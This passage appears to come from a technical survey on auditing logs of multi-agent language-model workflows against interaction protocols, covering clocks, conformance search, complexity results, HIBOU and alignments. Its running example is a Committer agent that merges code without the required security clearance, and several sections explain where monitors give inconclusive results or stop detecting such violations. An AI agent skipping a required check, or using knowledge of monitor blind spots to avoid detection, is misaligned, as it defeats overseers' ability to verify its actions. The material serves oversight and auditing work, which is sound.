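If the logs are complete and the messages have identifiers, the auditor can compute all the vector clocks afterwards, so carrying them on messages adds no information about order. Carrying them becomes useful when a log is missing. Suppose Tester's owner refuses to hand over its log. The arrows from Planner's !test to Committer's ?pass go through Tester, so the auditor can't draw them. But the vector clock on Committer's ?pass has 1 for Planner and 2 for Tester, which shows that !test came first and that Tester had two events by then. The auditor couldn't learn either fact from a Lamport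 clock of 4 on the same event.

Neither kind of clock tracks influence that travels outside the messages. Lamport's example is a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who then makes a request on another computer. The system may give the friend's request the lower clock value because it has no record of the call. Language-model agents have many such channels, including shared files, tickets and the people they work with. Lamport suggests passing the clock value along with the outside message. For a shared ticket, the software could store the editor's vector clock with each edit and treat reading the ticket as receiving a message.

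### Timestamps with a known error

Lamport's other remedy is to use physical clocks that are accurate enough. If every agent's clock is within e seconds of the true time, an event stamped s happened between s − e and s + e. One event certainly came before another if its interval ends before the other's begins, which requires their stamps to differ by more than 2e.

Suppose that in the suspect run, Committer's !merged is stamped 2 seconds before Security's !clear. If e is 0.5 seconds, stamps more than 1 second apart establish the order, so the merge came first. If e is 2 seconds, the stamps would have to be more than 4 seconds apart, so either event could have come first. The logs fail against version 1 in both cases. But if the auditor knows the merge came first, they can reject the explanation that clear arrived in time and Committer's logger dropped the event.

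The auditor can add an arrow to the graph wherever the timestamps determine the order, then repeat the cycle test. If a receipt is stamped more than 2e earlier than its send, the new arrow creates a cycle, which means that either the match is wrong or a clock was less accurate than the auditor assumed.

Good synchronisation can make e small. Lamport gives an algorithm that keeps any two clocks within about

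d(2κτ + ξ)

of each other. Here κ is the largest error in a clock's rate, τ is the longest time between messages on a link, ξ is the unpredictable part of the message delay, and d is the largest number of links between two agents. With a rate error of one in a million, a message every ten minutes, 50 milliseconds of unpredictable delay and direct links, the difference is about 51 milliseconds. Nearly all of it comes from the delay. Since a call to a language model often takes seconds, this would settle the order of many events.

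But e has to cover logging delays as well as clock error. If a logger stamps events when it writes them to disk in batches, the timestamps may be several seconds late even if its clock is perfect.

Runtime verification under *partial synchrony* assumes a known bound on the difference between clocks. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) writes the bound between any two clocks as ε and treats two events as ordered if their stamps are at least ε apart. Clocks that are each within e of the true time differ by at most 2e, so ε corresponds to 2e. The paper's monitor reports that a property holds if it holds under every timing the stamps allow, that it fails if it fails under every such timing, and otherwise that the result is inconclusive. Requiring a property to hold under every timing is stricter than joint conformance, which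 requires only one acceptable order.

An exact monitor has to consider every possible timing of the events. *Distributed Runtime Verification Under Partial Synchrony* (Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour, 2020) uses constraint solvers for this and spreads the work over several processors. Bonakdarpour and colleagues' approximate monitor gives each event a window of possible times and doesn't check that the times it combines could all occur in the same run. Its definite verdicts are always right, but it gives fewer of them than an exact monitor does.

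On random traces that the exact monitor could finish, the approximate one was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster. But it did badly on the deadline rule that every request needs a response within one time unit, where it was inconclusive on 68.9% of the violations that the exact monitor found. Running it first and using the exact monitor only for the undecided traces preserved every exact verdict, but was only 1.27 times faster than running the exact monitor on every trace, because the undecided traces, about a third of the total, accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's time.

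Less accurate clocks made the monitor slower. When it ran live on long traces, doubling ε multiplied its running time by 1.6 to 3.3. These figures may not apply to protocol logs, because the experiments used random signals, water tanks and drones, and the monitor ordered events only by their timestamps and each agent's own sequence. In a protocol run, messages between agents already determine much of the order, so less of it depends on the clocks.

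### What to add to a deployment

Message identifiers are the most valuable addition. They turn matching from a search, which may be infeasible or have several answers, into a lookup. The sender's software should create the identifier, and both agents' loggers should record it. An agent that takes a job from a shared board should log the identifier of the original message, not a new one that the board assigns. If a deployment can't add identifiers but already has Lamport clocks, the sender's name and clock value together can serve as the identifier, because an agent never uses the same value twice.

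Sequence numbers for each agent's events come next. At least half the arrows come from the agents' own logs, and without the numbers, they depend on the order of lines in a file or on timestamps that may be equal. Adding the numbers takes almost no effort and no cooperation between companies. A gap in them also reveals a missing record. If an agent runs parallel branches, each branch should have its own numbering.

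Vector clocks require more cooperation because every agent has to pass them on, and the list of counters in each clock grows with the number of agents. They are most useful when agents belong to different companies and one company may lose or withhold its log. The messaging software should update the list and keep it in the message's metadata, because if the language model had to copy the list into its own text, one wrong digit could create a false order or hide a real one.

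## Deciding whether complete logs fit the protocol together

If the protocol is implementable, an auditor with complete logs only needs to check each log separately and match the messages. For other protocols, these checks may not be enough, and the auditor also has to check whether any interleaving of the logs is an allowed run.

Trying the interleavings one at a time works only for very short runs, because even four logs of ten events each have about 4.7 × 10²¹ interleavings. But many interleavings pass through the same intermediate points, and what can follow from such a point depends only on how much of each log remains and what the protocol allows next. A program can therefore examine each combination of log positions once, and four logs of ten events have only 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations.

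### A search over positions

Weil-Kennedy and colleagues write the protocol as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with transitions between them, each carrying the name of an event. Every path from the start state to a final state spells out one allowed run. Their *centralized procedure* moves through the automaton and the logs at the same time. A state of the search consists of a position in each log and a state of the protocol. At each step, the program picks a log, reads its next event, and follows a protocol transition for that event. The logs pass if the program can reach the end of every log with the protocol in a final state:

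```
check(protocol, logs):
    start = (0, ..., 0, protocol.start)
    to_do = {start}
    seen  = {start}
    while to_do is not empty:
        remove some (p1, ..., pn, q) from to_do
        if no log has events left and q is final:
            return PASS
        for each agent i whose log has events left:
            e = the next event in log i after the first pi
            for each protocol state r that q reaches by e:
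                next = (p1, ..., pi + 1, ..., pn, r)
                if next is not in seen:
                    add next to seen and to to_do
    return FAIL
```

Each search path interleaves the logs' events while following a path in the automaton, so the procedure returns PASS exactly when the logs fit the protocol together.

The set `seen` stops the program from exploring a state again when it reaches that state by a different route. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues' pseudocode has no such set. It also never tests the starting state, so it would reject empty logs even if the protocol allows the agents to do nothing. A programmer who copies the pseudocode should add the set and a test of the starting state.

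If log i has |μᵢ| events and the protocol has |Q| states, the search has at most

|Q| · (|μ₁| + 1) · (|μ₂| + 1) · … · (|μₙ| + 1)

states. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues describe the procedure as having quadratic complexity, but they mean quadratic in this product, and the product grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four logs of 50 events have about 6.8 million combinations of positions, and eight logs of 50 have about 46 trillion. The search usually reaches only a small part of them, because most combinations would have an agent receive a message before anyone sent it.

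### The suspect run, step by step

The suspect run has nine events and 7,560 interleavings. Its logs contain three, two, two and two events, so there are at most 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 108 combinations of positions. An automaton for version 1 needs 33 states if it keeps the branches together until an event fits only one of them.

Write a position as the number of events read from Planner, Tester, Security and Committer. The search then goes as follows:

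1. At (0,0,0,0), the only possible event is Planner's !test.
2. Before Planner sends scan, Tester can receive test and send pass, and Committer can receive pass. This adds four positions, from (1,0,0,0) to (1,2,0,1).
3. At (1,2,0,1), Committer's next event is !merged. Version 1 allows this in the skip branch, even before Planner has sent skip, so the search moves to (1,2,0,2). But now the protocol needs !skip from Planner, whose next event is !scan. This is a dead end.
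4. From any of the four positions in step 2, the search can also take Planner's !scan. That leads into the scan branch, where the search finds 12 more positions. All of them lead to (2,2,2,1), where only Planner's ?merged and Committer's !merged remain. The protocol allows only ?clear, so this is a dead end too.

The search has now reached 18 states without finding an acceptable ending, and returns FAIL. Twenty different orders of events lead to the second dead end, but the program examines it only once. The same program could pass the logs of a proper scan run after reading ten events, because no choice it makes leads to a dead end.

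Replacing version 1's weak sequencing with strict sequencing shortens the search further and still permits the same sets of separate logs. The strict version has 17 states and allows only one order of events in each branch. On the suspect run, the program reads !test, ?test, !scan, ?scan, !pass, ?pass and !clear, then stops because the protocol requires ?clear but Committer's log has !merged. It visits eight states without having to make a choice.

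This shortcut applies only to separate logs without reliable timestamps. It is unsafe inside a parallel composition, where strict sequencing can rule out sets of logs that weak sequencing permits. Outside parallel compositions, it helps with loops. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues can turn an interaction into an automaton only if each pass through a loop finishes before the next begins. For separate logs, an auditor can usually meet that condition by replacing a weak loop with a strict one, but a parallel loop can't be replaced this way.

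### Checking locally first

The centralized procedure starts from scratch for every set of logs, and the auditor can't tell from a FAIL what kind of failure occurred. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues therefore propose a *semi-centralized procedure*, which prepares a separate automaton for each agent and reuses it for every session.

The program builds Committer's automaton with the same subset construction as Li and colleagues' projection, so each state of the automaton is a set of protocol states. It also attaches a piece of the global protocol to each transition, consisting of the places where Committer's event could have occurred and whatever the other agents could have done before Committer's next event. In the worst case, an agent's automaton has 2^|Q| states, one for each set of protocol states, but most of these sets never arise in practice.

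The check itself has three stages:

1. Each agent's automaton reads that agent's log. If it rejects the log, the result is a *local error* with the agent's name. Otherwise the program joins the pieces along the path into a *region*, the part of the protocol that the run could have visited according to this log.
2. The program intersects the regions. If the part they share has no path from the start to a final state, the result is an *intersection error*.
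3. If there is such a path, the program runs the centralized search on the shared part. The result is either a pass or a *central error*.

In the first stage, the program has to read the whole log before accepting it. The pseudocode instead returns a pass as soon as the part read so far would be acceptable on its own, so it is another listing not to copy literally.

All four logs of the suspect run pass the first stage. Planner's region contains no !skip and Committer's region contains no ?clear, because their logs lack those events. Every complete run of version 1 includes one of those two events, so the intersection has no path to a final state. The program returns an intersection error without having to search the interleavings.

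An investigator can learn more by leaving out one region at a time. Without Committer's region, the other three share a complete path through the scan branch. Leaving out any other agent's region still leaves three with no complete path in common. Committer's log is therefore the one that doesn't fit, though the protocol could still be at fault.

Central errors come mostly from loops, because a region records which parts of the protocol a run may have visited but not how many times. Suppose a protocol lets Planner send any number of test requests before the run ends, and Planner's log has three requests sent but Tester's has only two received. Each log is permitted on its own and both give the same region, so only the search can detect that the third request has no receipt.

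| Result | What it establishes | Where an investigator might look first |
|---|---|---|
| Local error | one agent's log matches no allowed run | that agent, or the labels in its log |
| Intersection error | every log is permitted, but the regions share no complete path | a branch that some agents took and others didn't |
| Central error | the regions share a complete path, but no interleaving of the logs is allowed | loops that the agents repeated a different number of times |

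The first two stages could also work for agents from different companies. Each company could check its own log and send the auditor only the region. A region reveals something about which branch the agent took, but less than the log does. The auditor would need the logs only for the third stage.

### The timings favour the simpler procedure

Weil-Kennedy and colleagues tested both procedures on four automata with 15 to 124 states from the AutomatArk benchmark collection. They generated multitraces with 200 to 250 events each and grouped them by result. The sets contained 196 to 2,017 multitraces. To produce central errors, for example, they took a correct run with a loop and repeated the loop a different number of times for each agent. The table gives the range of average running times across the four automata.

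| Result | Centralized (seconds) | Semi-centralized (seconds) | Automata on which semi-centralized was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.10–0.51 | 9.1–10.0 | 0 of 4 |
| Local error | 0.0007–4.1 | 0.0002–0.32 | 3 of 4 |
| Intersection error | 0.005–0.15 | 0.010–0.14 | 2 of 4 |
| Central error | 0.006–1.3 | 9.6–50 | 0 of 4 |
| Mixed | 0.08–1.4 | 2.7–8.0 | 0 of 4 |

The semi-centralized procedure was often much slower. It took between 19 and 94 times as long on logs that pass, and at least 38 times as long on central errors, reaching about 4,000 times on one automaton. It was faster mainly on local errors, by about 25 times on one automaton and nearly 1,000 times on another. Preparing the agents' automata took less than 2 milliseconds, so the setup doesn't explain the difference.

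The intersection doesn't seem to explain the extra time on passing logs either. Sets of logs that produce an intersection error go through the first two stages, and they never took more than 0.14 seconds. Most of the extra time must therefore come from the third stage, which runs the centralized search on an automaton no larger than the original. That should be at least as fast as running it on the whole protocol, so the cause may be the prototype's code rather than the method. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss this and describe both procedures as very efficient.

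Until someone finds the cause, an auditor would do best to combine the two. The local checks take time proportional to the length of each log and show which agent made a local error. If every log passes, the auditor can run the centralized search on the full automaton, and compute the intersection only for logs that fail. All these automata were small, and none of the multitraces came from real agents, so the ratios could be quite different for an agent workflow.

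### Why many agents make the problem hard

Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2020) prove in *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions (long version)* that deciding whether a set of logs fits a protocol together is NP-hard. Their proof translates a problem known to be hard into a protocol and a set of logs, so a fast method for checking logs would also solve that problem quickly.

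The puzzle is called 1-in-3-SAT. It consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each with three terms. A term is either a variable or its negation. The problem is to choose values that make exactly one term true in every clause. One of the paper's examples has two clauses:

(v₁ or not v₂ or v₄) and (v₁ or v₃ or not v₄)

The translation creates one agent for each clause, and each agent's log contains a single event, !m. For each variable, the protocol has a choice between two branches, one for true and one for false. In each branch, an agent sends m if that value makes a term in its clause true:

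| Variable | Branch for true | Branch for false |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | agents 1 and 2 send m | nothing happens |
| v₂ | nothing happens | agent 1 sends m |
| v₃ | agent 2 sends m | nothing happens |
| v₄ | agent 1 sends m | agent 2 sends m |

All four choices run in parallel, so a run of the protocol picks a value for every variable, and each agent sends m once for every true term in its clause. In the logs, each agent sends exactly once, so the logs conform if and only if some choice of values makes exactly one term true in each clause. They do conform, because if v₁ is false and the other three are true, agent 1's message comes from v₄ and agent 2's from v₃. No solution makes v₁ true, because v₁ alone would produce both messages, and v₄ adds another whichever value it has.

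The problem is hard even though every log in this construction has only one event, because the choices can be combined in many ways and the logs don't record which choices were made.

The problem can be hard even without a parallel operator. Suppose the states of an automaton are cities, each road into a city v is a transition named v, and a run can begin and end in any city. Each city has its own agent, whose log contains a single event named after the city. An allowed interleaving is then a route that visits every city exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is another well-known NP-complete problem.

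If the number of agents is fixed and the protocol is given as an automaton, the centralized search takes polynomial time, because its bound has a fixed number of factors. The search will often be practical for three or four agents. But the automaton may be far larger than the protocol's text. For example, a protocol that lets twenty messages travel in parallel can be written on one page. Each message may be unsent, in transit or received, so the automaton has 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion.

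A parallel operator can make even one agent's log hard to check. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) is about process mining, which compares records of business processes with models of those processes. It draws on an older result that deciding whether one sequence is a merge of several given sequences is NP-complete, even if the given sequences are all the same. A Planner that holds many identical conversations at once and logs them without session identifiers could leave an auditor with this problem. With the identifiers, the auditor can sort the events by conversation and check each conversation separately.

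Schwanen and van der Aalst also prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for a single sequence when at most a constant number of activities can be in progress at once. If the number of agents is also fixed, the centralized search takes polynomial time too, because the automaton then grows at most polynomially with the protocol. A deployer can impose such a limit by capping parallel tasks and undelivered messages in each session.

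### Rewriting the protocol as the logs unfold

Mahe and colleagues' tool, HIBOU, keeps the protocol as a term in the interaction language instead of building an automaton. After each event, it rewrites the term to describe what may still happen.

At each step, HIBOU lists the events that the current term allows next and compares them with the next event in each log. If one matches, HIBOU removes it from the log and replaces the term with what remains. If several match, HIBOU tries each as a separate path. A path fails if nothing matches, or if the logs are empty while the term still requires an event. The logs pass if at least one path empties them and ends with a term that allows the run to stop.

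Most of the rewriting just deletes an event or picks a branch, but weak sequencing needs more care. Suppose Planner may send test to Tester any number of times, and after that Tester sends pass to Committer:

```
seq( loop( Planner→Tester: test ),
     Tester→Committer: pass )
```

Tester has to finish its part of the loop before it sends pass. When HIBOU reads Tester's !pass, it must remove the loop, because another round would require Tester to receive test after sending pass. Mahe and colleagues call this step pruning. It removes whatever would need another event from the agent whose event was just read, and keeps everything else. If the first part is a choice and only one branch involves that agent, pruning removes just that branch.

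A proof checked with the proof assistant Coq establishes that the method passes a multitrace exactly when the protocol accepts it. The method handles all three kinds of loop, including the parallel loop that Weil-Kennedy and colleagues exclude. It also expands only the parts of the protocol that the logs lead to, which could save a lot of work if the protocol is large and the session short. HIBOU can draw each step, so an auditor can see which event blocked each path.

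The drawback is that HIBOU repeats the rewriting for every session. Tester's !pass also appears in both branches of version 1, so if Tester sends pass before Planner chooses, HIBOU has to follow one path that assumes scan and another that assumes skip. The 33-state automaton keeps both possibilities in one state until an event separates them. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues timed only their own two procedures, so their figures don't show which approach is faster. Rewriting is probably more convenient for a single session of an unusual protocol, while an automaton makes more sense for thousands of sessions of the same protocol.

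### Finding the nearest allowed run

Both kinds of search end in a yes or a no. Process mining has a method called *alignment* that also shows how far the logs are from an allowed run. It pairs the logged events with the events of such a run, using three kinds of move:

- In a *synchronous move*, the log and the protocol advance together on the same event.
- In a *log move*, only the log advances, because the allowed run doesn't contain the event.
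- In a *model move*, only the protocol advances, because the log lacks an event that the allowed run requires.

Under the usual costs, a synchronous move has cost 0 and every other move has cost 1. An optimal alignment has the lowest total cost. Schwanen and van der Aalst point out that checking whether a trace fits the model is the special case of looking for an alignment with total cost 0.

The suspect run has an optimal alignment of cost 1, which adds a single event to Committer's log:

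```
Committer's log     ?pass     —       !merged
nearest scan run    ?pass     ?clear  !merged
```

This locates the problem faster than a bare FAIL would. The nearest skip run is much further away, at five edits. To reach it, the alignment has to drop !scan, ?scan and !clear and add !skip and ?skip.

A low cost doesn't mean that the violation was minor, because the alignment is the same whether Committer merged without clearance or received the clearance and failed to log it. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that analysts may give different events different costs, since some deviations matter more to the business. Doing so can change the explanation. If an auditor sets the cost of a missing ?clear to 10 because it is serious, the skip run becomes the nearest, and the alignment suggests that Planner and Security were in the wrong branch. An auditor who wants to measure severity should do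 it separately, after using plain costs to find the nearest run.

Ties are another problem. *FoldA* (2025), which presents its own alignment method, notes that current techniques pick arbitrarily among equally good alignments. In the two-deployer run, where one pair of agents deployed v1 and the other v2, changing either pair's messages to match the other's has an alignment cost of 4. A tool that reports only one of these alignments would make one pair seem at fault, though nothing in the logs favors that alignment over the other. The auditor should ask for all the optimal alignments before assigning blame.

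Standard alignment methods take a single sequence of events, which separate logs don't provide. *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings* (Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster, 2025) presents a method that accepts partially ordered events. Its data come from business records, in which one event precedes another if it ended before the other started. A multitrace is also partially ordered, with one chain of events for each agent, so the method should carry over. An alignment with no deviations would then mean that the logs jointly conform to the protocol.

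Their method represents the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as the work progresses. It combines the net for the logs with the net for the model, so that each step of the combined net is one of the three moves. It then *unfolds* the combined net, writing out its possible runs as a branching structure that leaves independent events unordered. The program first extends the partial run with the lowest total penalty for its moves, and stops when a run reaches the end. The result lists events that appear only in the logs or only in the model, and any order between events that holds in one but not the other. Siddiqui and colleagues built this method into Cortado, an existing process-mining tool.

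They compared the method with an older one that explores the interleavings. On artificial processes in which 70% of the structure was parallel, a version of the new method that estimates the remaining cost was the fastest. When 30% was parallel, the methods performed about the same. On a real log with 262,200 events, the older method was faster for traces with few deviations. The new method did better for traces with many deviations when checked against the more complex of two models. In both cases the running time grew roughly exponentially with the cost of the deviations, so the sessions that most need an explanation are likely to take the longest.

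Alignment can also be harder than a yes-or-no check in theory. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that alignment is PSPACE-complete for *safe* Petri nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token, and they leave open whether it always reduces to the plain membership question. Alignment is NP-complete for process trees, a simpler notation built from sequence, choice, parallel and loop operators, but solvable in polynomial time if each label occurs only once in the tree. Version 1 doesn't meet that condition because pass and merged appear in both branches. An auditor with many sessions can save time by running the yes-or-no check on all of them and aligning only those that fail.

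## Deciding when records are missing

The checks for complete logs treat an event with no record as one that never happened. If Committer's logger drops ?clear from a proper scan run of version 1, the logs match those of the suspect run. The check then reports a violation even though every agent followed the protocol.

An auditor can often still reach a verdict, but the method depends on which records could be missing:

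- A log may *stop early*, because the agent crashed or somebody collected the log before the session ended.
- A log may *start late*, because logging began after the session did or the system had already deleted the oldest records.
- An agent may have *no log at all*.
- *Single records* may be missing from anywhere in a log.

If a log can only stop early, consecutive records describe consecutive events, so the auditor knows that Committer did nothing between ?pass and !merged. The auditor can't know this if the logger sometimes drops single records.

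### Three verdicts

Call a complete multitrace a *completion* of the surviving logs if the assumed kind of loss could have reduced it to them. The verdict is then:

- *pass* if every completion has joint conformance;
- *violation* if no completion has it;
- *inconclusive* if some completions have it and others don't.

The only completion of complete logs is the logs themselves, so their verdict is the same as before. Allowing for more kinds of loss can only add completions, which can turn a violation into an inconclusive result. A violation found when allowing for several kinds of loss is still a violation when only some of those kinds are allowed.

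Logs rarely pass when records may be missing, because an agent whose log stops early could always have done something forbidden afterwards. To pass them, the auditor needs evidence that limits what could be missing. For example, suppose Tester's sequence numbers show that exactly one record is missing, just before !pass. If the other three logs are complete and delivery is reliable, the missing record can only be ?test, and the logs pass.

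HIBOU, the checker that rewrites the protocol as it reads the logs, reports *WeakPass* when the logs are incomplete but at least one completion conforms. Under the definitions above, this is usually an inconclusive result. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) uses three similar verdicts for partially ordered executions, and the order in which the monitor reads independent events doesn't affect the verdict. The uncertainty there is about how the execution will continue, whereas an auditor of finished sessions is uncertain about what already happened.

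### Logs that stop early

Take a proper scan run in which two of the loggers stopped too soon:

| Agent | What happened | Surviving log |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | !test !scan ?merged | !test !scan |
| Tester | ?test !pass | ?test |
| Security | ?scan !clear | ?scan !clear |
| Committer | ?pass ?clear !merged | ?pass ?clear !merged |

Letting the protocol stop early too, by looking for an interleaving that is the beginning of an allowed run, doesn't work here. Committer's log contains the receipt ?pass, but no log contains the send !pass, and any beginning of a run that includes the receipt also includes the send. So the surviving logs can't be combined into the beginning of any run, even though each is the beginning of a full log. To guarantee that they could be, all the loggers would have to stop at the same point in the run, which is hard to do without a shared clock.

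Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, solve this with *lifeline removal*. When an agent's log runs out, the checker deletes that agent from what remains of the protocol and carries on with the others. For a set of agents H, the operator is:

```
remove(H, nothing)  =  nothing
remove(H, event)    =  nothing, if the event belongs to an agent in H
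                       event, otherwise
remove(H, f(A, B))  =  f(remove(H, A), remove(H, B))   for strict, seq, par, alt
remove(H, loop(A))  =  loop(remove(H, A))              for all three loops
```

HIBOU can check the logs above as follows:

1. It reads !test and ?test. Tester's log has run out, so HIBOU deletes Tester. This leaves Committer's ?pass without a send to wait for:

```
alt( seq( Planner→Security: scan,
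          Committer?pass,
          Security→Committer: clear,
          Committer→Planner: merged ),
     seq( Planner→Security: skip,
          Committer?pass,
          Committer→Planner: merged ) )
```

2. It reads !scan, which leaves only the scan branch. Planner's log has run out, so HIBOU deletes Planner, including the receipt of merged.
3. It reads ?scan and !clear, then deletes Security.
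4. It reads ?pass, ?clear and !merged. Every log is now empty, so the result is WeakPass.

The protocol doesn't have to reach its end, because some agents may have carried on after their logs stopped.

Mahe and colleagues prove two results about this method in their later paper on lifeline removal. First, deleting agents from a protocol leaves a smaller protocol, which permits exactly the sets of logs you get by deleting those agents' logs from the sets the original permits. Second, the search succeeds if and only if the surviving logs can be extended at their ends into a multitrace the protocol accepts. The order of deletion doesn't matter, so HIBOU deletes all agents whose logs have run out before it reads another event.

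The problem is NP-hard, like the one for complete logs. Mahe and colleagues adapt the earlier proof from 1-in-3-SAT to 3SAT, which requires at least one true term in every clause instead of exactly one. Each clause's agent has a log containing a single receipt, ?m. A clause with three true terms gives its agent three receipts, but the log still fits because logging may have stopped after the first. The construction needs only sequencing and choice, so a designer can't avoid the worst case by leaving out parallel composition.

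### Two ways to shorten the search

*Partial-order reduction* avoids trying different orders of events when one order is enough. After step 1 above, HIBOU could read either Planner's !scan or Committer's ?pass. Reading ?pass first would mean following two paths, because it could belong to either branch in Committer's part of the protocol, whereas !scan has only one possible place in Planner's part. Mahe and colleagues call an event like !scan *one-unambiguous* and prove that the checker can safely read it first and ignore the alternatives.

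The more familiar test, whether two events lead to the same result in either order, isn't safe here. Mahe and colleagues give an example with two receipts, a and b. Reading a and then b leads to every state that reading b and then a does, plus one more. Yet the search can succeed only if it reads b first.

After each step, HIBOU's *local analysis* compares what remains of each log with that agent's part of the remaining protocol. If any log no longer fits, the path must fail, so HIBOU abandons it. All four logs of the suspect run fit at the start. Once HIBOU has read !test, ?test and !scan, however, only the scan branch is left, and Committer's ?pass !merged is not the beginning of its part of that branch. HIBOU can therefore prove a violation after reading three events, even if every log may have stopped early.

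To test both techniques, Mahe and colleagues generated 100 random protocols with five agents and six messages. For each protocol, they produced 240 accepted multitraces of up to 30 events, a shortened version of each multitrace, and three kinds of altered version. They limited each check to three seconds on a laptop processor. The table shows how many checks ran out of time.

| Techniques used | 88,007 sets of logs that fit | 27,557 that don't |
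|---|---|---|
| Neither | 198 | 199 |
| Partial-order reduction | 37 | 58 |
| Local analysis | 0 | 16 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When the logs do fit, local analysis can still cut off wrong branches, but adding it to partial-order reduction tended to make these checks slightly slower. Mahe and colleagues suggest running two searches in parallel, both with partial-order reduction but only one with local analysis, and using the first answer.

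A tolerant check also accepts many altered logs. Inserting a random event into shortened logs made them stop fitting the protocol in 89% of cases. Swapping two events within one log did so in only 28%, and replacing one agent's log with its log from another run did so in under 3%. Accepting the rest was correct, because they could be the beginnings of logs from an allowed run. But the suspect run is also a mixture of logs from different runs, and HIBOU accepted most such mixtures in this test. Random protocols may be more permissive than ones a person would write, so the check could catch more altered logs in real workflows.

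### Agents with no log

A missing log is equivalent to one that stopped before its first record, so HIBOU removes that agent from the protocol at the start. In the 2022 paper's example, a broker logs the receipt of a subscription, but nobody observes the subscriber. The receipt has no matching send, but the logs fit the protocol once the subscriber is removed.

This treatment loses information if the auditor knows that an agent's empty log is complete. In version 1, Security always receives either scan or skip, so a complete but empty log from Security is a violation. HIBOU's removal mode would treat Security as unobserved and miss the violation. For the same reason, the auditor can't specify in this mode that Committer's log is complete while Tester's may not be.

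### Logs that start late

Lifeline removal doesn't help if a log starts late, because it deletes an agent only after the last record in its log. For example, if Planner's log begins with !scan, Tester's ?test has no send before it, but Planner can't be deleted yet because its log still has records.

*Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that can simulate unseen events. It can simulate them only before an agent's first surviving record or after its last, so it can't fill a gap in the middle of a log. Here it simulates !test, reads ?test, and continues. The method also accepts a joint log from several agents that share a clock, which may suit agents that one company runs on the same machine.

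If the protocol has loops, the checker could simulate events forever. Mahe and colleagues prevent this with two counters. One limits how many loops the checker may enter and starts at the depth of the most deeply nested loop. The other starts at the number of events outside loops. Simulating events runs the counters down, and reading a real record resets both. Suppose Planner sends Tester test requests in a loop, and only Tester's log survives, with fifty receipts. The checker can simulate one send, read one receipt, reset the counters, and repeat this until it reaches the end of the log.

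The limit is too tight when requests overlap. Suppose Planner may have any number of requests open at once, and its logger starts after Planner has sent three requests, so the log begins ?result ?result ?result. To explain this, the checker would have to simulate three requests in a row, but the counter allows only one loop. It can't simulate the others later, because by then it has started reading Planner's log. Multiplying the limit by the number of surviving events would solve this, but can make the search exponentially larger.

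If the search succeeds, it proves that the surviving logs fit an allowed run. If it fails, Mahe and colleagues call the result inconclusive, meaning that the search found no explanation within its limits and that there may be none to find. This differs from the sense of "inconclusive" defined above. In a protocol without loops, such as version 1, the limits never stop the search, so an auditor can treat a failure as a violation.

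In one experiment, the checker recognised all 7,996 partial runs that can be made by cutting a set of accepted runs at both ends. In another, with a less sequential protocol and up to 30 repetitions of its loops, it recognised most of the cut runs and gave an inconclusive result on a few.

HIBOU offers the different checks as separate modes, so choosing a mode means choosing an assumption about loss:

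| Mode | What may be missing | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| accept | nothing | Pass, Fail |
| prefix | everything after one point in the whole run | Pass, WeakPass, Fail |
| eliminate | the end of any log, or a whole log | Pass, WeakPass, Fail |
| simulate | the start and end of any log, or a whole log | Pass, WeakPass, WeakFail |

### Skipping events in a finite automaton

If the protocol is a finite automaton, the auditor can avoid these limits. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues' search over positions assumes complete logs, but it needs only one new kind of step. In a *skip*, the protocol advances by one of agent i's events while the position in agent i's log stays the same. The kind of loss determines when the search may skip:

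| Kind of loss | When the search may skip an event of agent i |
|---|---|
| The log may stop early | after reading all of log i |
| The log may start late | before reading any of log i |
| There is no log | always |
| Single records may be missing | always, or only where the sequence numbers have a gap |

The search succeeds under the same condition as for complete logs and has the same maximum number of states. It therefore always ends, and it still takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed. If the search fails, no completion of the logs conforms to the protocol, and the verdict is a violation.

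The auditor can also choose a different rule for each agent, for example by treating Committer's log as complete and Tester's as possibly cut. Simulation is still useful for protocols with parallel loops, which Weil-Kennedy and colleagues can't turn into finite automata.

### Single missing records

Some violations can't be explained by missing records, however many are missing. In the two-deployer run, where both pairs had to deploy the same version, the logs contain !v1 and !v2, and no allowed run contains both. In the suspect run, the violation is the absence of a receipt of clear, and a faulty logger could produce the same logs. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* describes an algorithm by Joshi and colleagues that tests for a similar difference. Given a rule in temporal logic, the algorithm determines whether a monitor can still check the rule soundly after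 a temporary loss of events.

One approach is to adapt the protocol to what the loggers can see. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues, in *Agent Interaction Protocols*, assign each kind of event a likelihood L that the monitor observes it, and choose a threshold T:

- if L = 0, delete the event from the protocol;
- if 0 < L ≤ T, make the event optional;
- if L > T, keep the event as it is.

A test of this approach used an auction protocol in which the monitor observed a buy message half the time. The message became optional at a threshold of 0.7 and stayed compulsory at 0.4.

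Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can miss more violations. Suppose Committer's logger records ?clear 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, ?clear stays compulsory, and about 50 of every 1,000 proper scan runs will fail only because the logger missed it. With a threshold of 0.97, ?clear becomes optional and these false alarms stop. But the suspect run then conforms to the adapted protocol, so the check no longer detects a merge without clearance. Since the scan branch exists to obtain clearance, an auditor would do better to keep ?clear compulsory and report runs without it as inconclusive.

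Deleting events can also undo a repair to the protocol. In version 2, Committer learns which branch Planner chose, so the auditor can detect an early merge from Committer's log alone. If the loggers don't record the messages needs-clearance and no-clearance, deleting them from version 2 gives version 1, and the auditor has to compare logs again. Ancona and colleagues make the same point about monitors. A single monitor that sees all the remaining messages works well with such a protocol, but separate monitors may be unable to check the order of two messages if the event that connected them is no longer visible.

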